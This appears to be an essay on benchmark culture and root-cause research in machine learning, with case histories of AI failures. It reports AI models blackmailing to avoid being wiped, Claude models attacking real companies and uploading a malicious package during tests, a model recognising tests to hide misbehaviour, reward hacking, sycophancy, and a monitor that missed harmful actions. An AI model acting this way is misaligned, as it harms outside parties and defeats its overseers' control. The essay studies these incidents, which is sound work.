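The first contest, in 1987, was between a program that followed rules written by experts and one that used statistics. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly, then won decisively the next year against more competitors. The results settled years of argument in favour of the method with less theory behind it.

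Koch and Peterson argue that major conferences gradually came to usually require a record score for publication instead of a new theoretical idea. Papers had often included graphs showing how quickly a method learned from additional examples, but tables of accuracy largely replaced these. After AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012, papers on deep neural networks multiplied while work on other methods stagnated. Koch and Peterson call the result a *monoculture*. The safest choice for a researcher was to improve the best existing network slightly.

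Their data shows the growth of deep learning, but they did not compare accepted papers with rejected ones, so the claim about publication remains an informed judgement. They also attribute the growth to faster chips, larger datasets and funding from technology companies. A monoculture of methods is different from a preference for patches, since researchers can still study the causes of failures in deep networks.

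*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the argument, suggests that benchmarks favoured large networks, which were so hard to understand that experts struggled to judge them by anything except their scores. If that is right, explaining failures became harder at the same time as it became less necessary for a researcher's career.

Some leading researchers thought it reasonable to use methods that nobody could yet explain. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in a prize speech in 2017, Yann LeCun replied that avoiding effective methods because nobody can explain them yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. The success of adversarial training, which still has no settled explanation, gives his view some support.

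### Does explaining things pay less?

In language processing, papers that try to explain how models behave attract many citations, which suggests that work can earn credit without a record score. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied the citations among 185,384 papers connected with the field's two main conferences. They focused on "interpretability and analysis", which they define broadly as work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems. This category includes much root-cause research, but also studies that only describe what models can do.

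The number of these papers at the two conferences grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth among subject areas that existed throughout that period. A random paper of this kind from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better. Most of the citations seem to have come from outside the subfield, although this result depends on a program's estimates of each citing paper's subject.

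This is the best available test of the critics' claim about credit, and the result counts against it. However, the test covers only published papers. If reviewers reject explanations without a record score, or students avoid the subject because they expect rejection, the citations will not show it.

Mosbach and colleagues also found that many new methods build on this work's findings, but the most influential papers from outside the subfield cite it without having been driven by it. Most of the 138 people they surveyed in the field thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without this research, but not impossible. Nearly a third considered it unimportant for engineering large language models. The respondents probably leaned in its favour, since the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and 39% of respondents worked in the subfield. So researchers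 do value explanations, but engineers can often build successful systems without them.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks make weak claims easier to spot. RobustBench, for example, lists published defences that hardly work alongside much better ones, so anyone can compare them. A shared test can also help an unpopular idea gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. Nobody can check this, but the 1987 speech contest shows that a test can overturn expert opinion.

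Researchers still don't fully understand why benchmarks work as well as they do. Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers publish it online and reuse it repeatedly. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) sets out the assumptions needed to draw conclusions from a benchmark score. A score is enough to predict how often a model will make mistakes on new items if the model was not trained on the test items, the test items and the new ones are independent random draws from the same population, and there are enough test items. A broader claim, such as that image recognition in general has progressed, needs further assumptions and evidence for each.

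Those conditions are reasonable for a test of factual questions if users ask similar ones, but much less so for jailbreaks, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can use it every time. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well a patch will hold up against people trying to defeat it.

In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) wants reviewers to judge a paper's idea before its score. An idea, in this sense, is a claim about how or why a system behaves a certain way. Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to work out a *signature*, a pattern that ought to appear in real models if the idea is right, and then design an experiment to look for it. The experiment should include a case in which the pattern ought to weaken or vanish. Such experiments can be small, Diaz-Rodriguez adds, so researchers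 without large computers could do them.

One of his examples concerns how networks learn. Mathematicians had shown that an infinitely wide network would learn in a simple way that a formula describes exactly. If this idea applies to real networks, they should follow the formula early in training, and wider ones should follow it more closely. Researchers tested both predictions on standard collections of photographs, and both held. They used this familiar benchmark data to check an explanation rather than to set a record.

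Diaz-Rodriguez does not measure how often reviewers reject such papers, and his examples are all well-known successes, so the field evidently has room for some of this work. His approach also suits publicized failures, and Miao and Kearns tested the mathematical theory of hallucination in much this way. An engineer looking for a patch could instead use the hallucination rate they measured as a score and try one method after another until the rate fell.

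## What laboratories did after their own failures and setbacks

The companies that build AI models can search for causes in ways outsiders can't, because they can inspect the training data, change it and retrain the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of what they did after some of their own failures. The companies chose which failures to write about and how much to reveal, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how often a laboratory looks for a cause instead of settling for a patch. The accounts are more useful as case histories, especially where a company tested its explanation or had to correct it.

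### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new instructions were a patch because they left the model itself unchanged. Restoring the old version removed the cause along with the rest of the update, and OpenAI could do it without knowing which change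 was responsible.

Willison (2025), on his technology blog, called the first post "relatively thin" but welcomed a longer one that followed, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. The longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave a tentative diagnosis. OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes replies and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

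A simple example shows how that could happen. Suppose there are only two signals, and the main one has weight w:

score = w × main signal + (1 − w) × user ratings

In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal's weight, w, is 0.8 and users' scores get the remaining 0.2, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If w falls to 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Training can therefore start to favour flattery although neither signal has changed.

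OpenAI did not publish a test of this diagnosis. It could have retrained the model without the user ratings, then without each of the other changes, and measured sycophancy each time. Since it suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, it would also have needed to test them in groups.

The explanation of how the problem got past OpenAI's checks is firmer, because it concerns the company's own decisions. The update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

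Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its launch tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to refine its training, but most of the changes it described were meant to catch future failures before release. The episode therefore seems to have brought an existing research subject into the company's launch decisions. The posts do not show whether it also led OpenAI to put more researchers on the causes of sycophancy.

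### Claude models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model has to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the tests, which an outside partner had built, gave it access. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

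In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software comes, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. At the time, Anthropic regarded the three incidents as closer to operational failures. It concluded that the models had attacked real targets by mistake, because they had referred to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning.

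By September, Anthropic had decided that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers had since run *resampling* experiments, in which they restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was a simulation, stronger signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Those signs made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Short of that, its actions did not meaningfully change.

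Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single pieces of the same evidence without the preceding record were also much more likely to think they came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had shown *biased reasoning*, by interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and *recklessness*, by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The other models responded differently to the same kind of mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped after recognizing that its target was real, but this may have been luck. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped only about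 5% of the time.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet, so the configuration mistake was a necessary cause. The models' behaviour was also a necessary cause, because a more cautious model would have stopped when it encountered signs of a real network. Closing the connection completely fixes the configuration mistake but only patches the behaviour, since the model would behave just as recklessly the next time it had internet access.

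The company also searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. It studied milder examples, such as a model deciding that a shortcut was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. If training had rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more common over time, but in Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training. This is evidence against training having rewarded the reasoning, although the mild examples may have little to do with the severe ones.

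Another possibility involved exercises meant to teach restraint, some of which made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early exercises of this kind and one without. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Like OpenAI, the company had chosen the version people liked despite a weak warning sign. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

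A later experiment supports this judgement. The researchers resumed training Mythos 5 from a midway point, using a broader set of exercises. The median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The finished Mythos 5 had a median of 4. This is good evidence that the exercises help, but it doesn't show what caused the biased reasoning, because a remedy can work even when its absence didn't cause the problem.

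Anthropic has stronger evidence that *reward hacking* may cause a related fault. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by a method that the developers did not intend. The researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on exercises that encouraged it. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did. Reward hacking can therefore lead to such attacks, but this does not prove that it caused the four real incidents.

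The incidents changed what Anthropic measures. It had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, and it now includes simulated versions of the incidents in its standard tests. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, which makes it hard to predict what they would do on a real network.

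Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came out between the first report and the assessment, and by September the company had introduced programs that monitor its models and can halt a run. One of its existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat them as having no real consequences. When the researchers removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic would have had less reason to look for this weakness if it had accepted the July explanation.

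Anthropic was investigating itself, and its conclusions fit its own argument that safety research needs more time. But it published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check its interpretation. It also gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, wide access to records and staff for at least eight weeks. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists another report, from October, on unintended actions by its models. Outsiders can check more of this account than of OpenAI's, though they still can't know what Anthropic left out.

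### Training on the test or on reasons

Four months before the assessment, Anthropic published the closest thing to a direct experiment on patches and deeper repairs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response to a failure it had publicized itself in 2025. In a fictional scenario, a model learns from a company's emails that the company is about to wipe it and that the man responsible is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe.

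Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. Anthropic's safety training might have encouraged the behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. They came to favour the gap. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. They suggest that the model, with little relevant training, treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction.

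Some of their experiments test this idea directly. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Further reinforcement learning for harmlessness reduced the misbehaviour, which counts against the idea that training was encouraging it.

The researchers then compared remedies using three *honeypots*, test scenarios designed to get a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The obvious remedy was to train it on similar scenarios, so they had Claude generate tens of thousands and kept about 10,000 in which the model did not misbehave.

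Next they changed the replies. While generating the examples, they gave the model extra instructions to think carefully about ethics and to act openly, then removed the instructions before training. The model resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but in the new set it more often explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried a different kind of example, in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the model for advice. The model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. These were the results:

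| Training examples | Approximate size in tokens | Rate of bad behaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same method with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour had surprisingly little effect by itself. Training on advice to users worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios resembling the test, and it used about one twenty-eighth as much text.

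The more important comparison used a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Google's block on the word "gorilla" had a similar drawback. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models without this training.

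The experiment doesn't quite show that reasons carry over to new situations while examples don't. The largest set of test-like scenarios apparently contained the ethical reasoning too, and training on it still produced worse audit results than training on advice. The advice examples also differed from the scenarios in who faced the dilemma, in having no tools, and in how Claude prepared the replies, and any of these differences might have helped.

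Another result does show that the content of the replies matters. Claude drafted each reply in the advice examples, then rewrote it to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour on the honeypots was 19%, almost as high as without any added training. The training examples were advice with or without the rewriting, so the quality of the replies must account for most of the gain. A clearer test of whether reasons matter would train one model on advice that only recommends the right action and another on advice that also explains it, then put both through the audit.

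The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, even though the stories were not about blackmail. This fits the explanation that the model had been following science fiction, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which feature of the stories made the difference. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied its new methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Later models still took part in the break-ins, so these methods did not prevent every kind of reckless behaviour.

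Kutasov and colleagues still consider narrow training sensible for a small fault, such as training directly against one particular jailbreak. For larger faults, they now combine root-cause research with mitigation. They propose a cause, test it by experiment, look for a remedy that also improves results on a test unlike the training, and only then apply the remedy to a full-scale model.

### Two interpretability teams change course

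Interpretability researchers have also reconsidered how much they need to understand, this time after disappointing research results as well as failures. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks, working out everything a network has learned to do and how it does it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that the team had turned to practical safety problems and would measure its progress on specific tasks.

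Their main regret was about sparse autoencoders, the tools that Gorton and Lewis used to look for superposition. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and improved their technical scores, such as how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a network's internal activity, but nobody knew what a slightly better score meant for understanding the network. The researchers learned much more when they finally tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, and most of it was discouraging. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built with autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

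Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios like those tests, which may have taught it what a test looks like. Interpretability researchers found an internal pattern associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had exposed a hidden failure while still far from a full account of how the model works.

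Nanda and colleagues argue that AI is advancing quickly, that full reverse-engineering still looks very distant, and that researchers without a concrete task can easily fool themselves. They don't claim that full reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop attempting it. Because a task can mislead a team just as a benchmark can, they ask in advance whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress.

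When the DeepMind team published its plan on a forum, one critic replied that the most important discoveries rarely come from research planned to be useful. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only projects likely to pay off within ten years. He thought researchers who judge every project by its expected impact lose the curiosity that leads to deep explanations. He added that he was thinking mainly of other parts of AI safety, and considered the team's plan more principled than those. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

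The argument from Newton and Darwin relies on famous successes and leaves out all the curious people who discovered nothing important. But research for an immediate purpose does have a drawback. It will probably favour questions that existing methods can answer, and the cause of a failure may not be one of them. How much this matters depends on how soon the answers are needed, since a theory that takes thirty years to develop won't help with models that companies release next year.

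A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly sought a complete account of how neural networks work, but now focuses more on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Tools that read a model's internal activity could help to show what the written reasoning leaves out.

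Lindsey also names the cybersecurity incidents and other unwanted behaviour, some of it publicized, as a reason for the team's change of direction. These failures created a need to find out why a model had acted as it did and to explain this to the public. The team moved away from a general theory of neural networks and towards monitoring and the causes of particular failures, though it still plans to do some basic science. A count of papers might show this as a decline in basic interpretability, whose share of safety papers at major conferences had already fallen, and miss the new work on causes.

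Some interpretability researchers think the ambitious goal is closer than these teams suppose. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire like Gorton and Lewis, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project he had started could make sense of only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. Using better tools, he now estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job and another 7% have two related ones.

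Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages come from preliminary checks that depend on what counts as a single job. Knowing what each neuron responds to also falls far short of knowing why a model uploaded a malicious package. But if he is right, both teams gave up some of their work on full understanding just as it was becoming easier. The superposition account of adversarial examples would also lose support in real networks.
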